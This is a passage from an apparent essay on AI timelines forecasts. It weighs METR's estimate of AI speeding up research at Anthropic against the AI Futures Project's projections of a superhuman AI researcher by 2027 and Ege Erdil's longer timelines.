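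The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore compatible with the failures at Epoch AI. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding covers one company and rests partly on redacted forecasts. If it is right, judgement either matters less in AI research than in Epoch AI's work or is improving quickly enough to keep up.

The acceleration also complicates the case for the direction hypothesis. In 2025, AI helped with AI research much less than *AI 2027* had predicted, which fitted the idea that forecasters date conjunctive outcomes too early. A year later, the speed-up was larger than the same forecasters expected. One explanation is that partial acceleration isn't conjunctive, because AI can speed up research by taking over any large part of it. To replace the researchers, AI would have to do every part. Only replacing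 them would properly test the hypothesis, and AI hasn't reached that milestone.

### Back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to METR's estimate within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, assuming no one deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given an even chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters now also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

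They convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the total speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it on a multiplicative scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The 1.7-times speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that earlier grading had found to be ahead of reality. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

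The group tried several ways of projecting the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste" (judgement about what to study) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
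| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent evidence, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the largest single influence on their forecasts. If the total speed-up is only 1.3, which would not surprise METR, the same calculation puts AI's part at about 1.23, barely more than the 1.2 that the group uses for May 2026, and most of the apparent surge would disappear. If the total is 3, AI's part is about 2.4, and the forecasts may be too cautious.

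The model's treatment of judgement is also weak. When the group fits its full model to the 1.7, the resulting estimate is usually that AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled a median researcher's. That estimate is inferred from the pace of progress rather than measured, and faster coding or cheaper experiments might have produced the same pace. Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks are closer to a direct measurement and suggest a lower level, though they don't test taste at a leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary.

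Ege Erdil, who had faulted economists for assuming that AI's abilities would stay as they were, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers, so only part of the 13-year gap between the forecasts reflects disagreement, but Erdil does think a sudden leap is much less likely.

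METR's estimate isn't enough to decide between them, even if it is exactly right. At twice the old pace, AI would make as much progress between November 2026 and the end of 2027 as it used to make in a little over two years. That would be enough for a superhuman researcher only if the last missing ability were already about that close, or if the pace kept rising. An index of well-specified tasks can show how fast AI is improving, but it gives little information about how far AI is from having research judgement.
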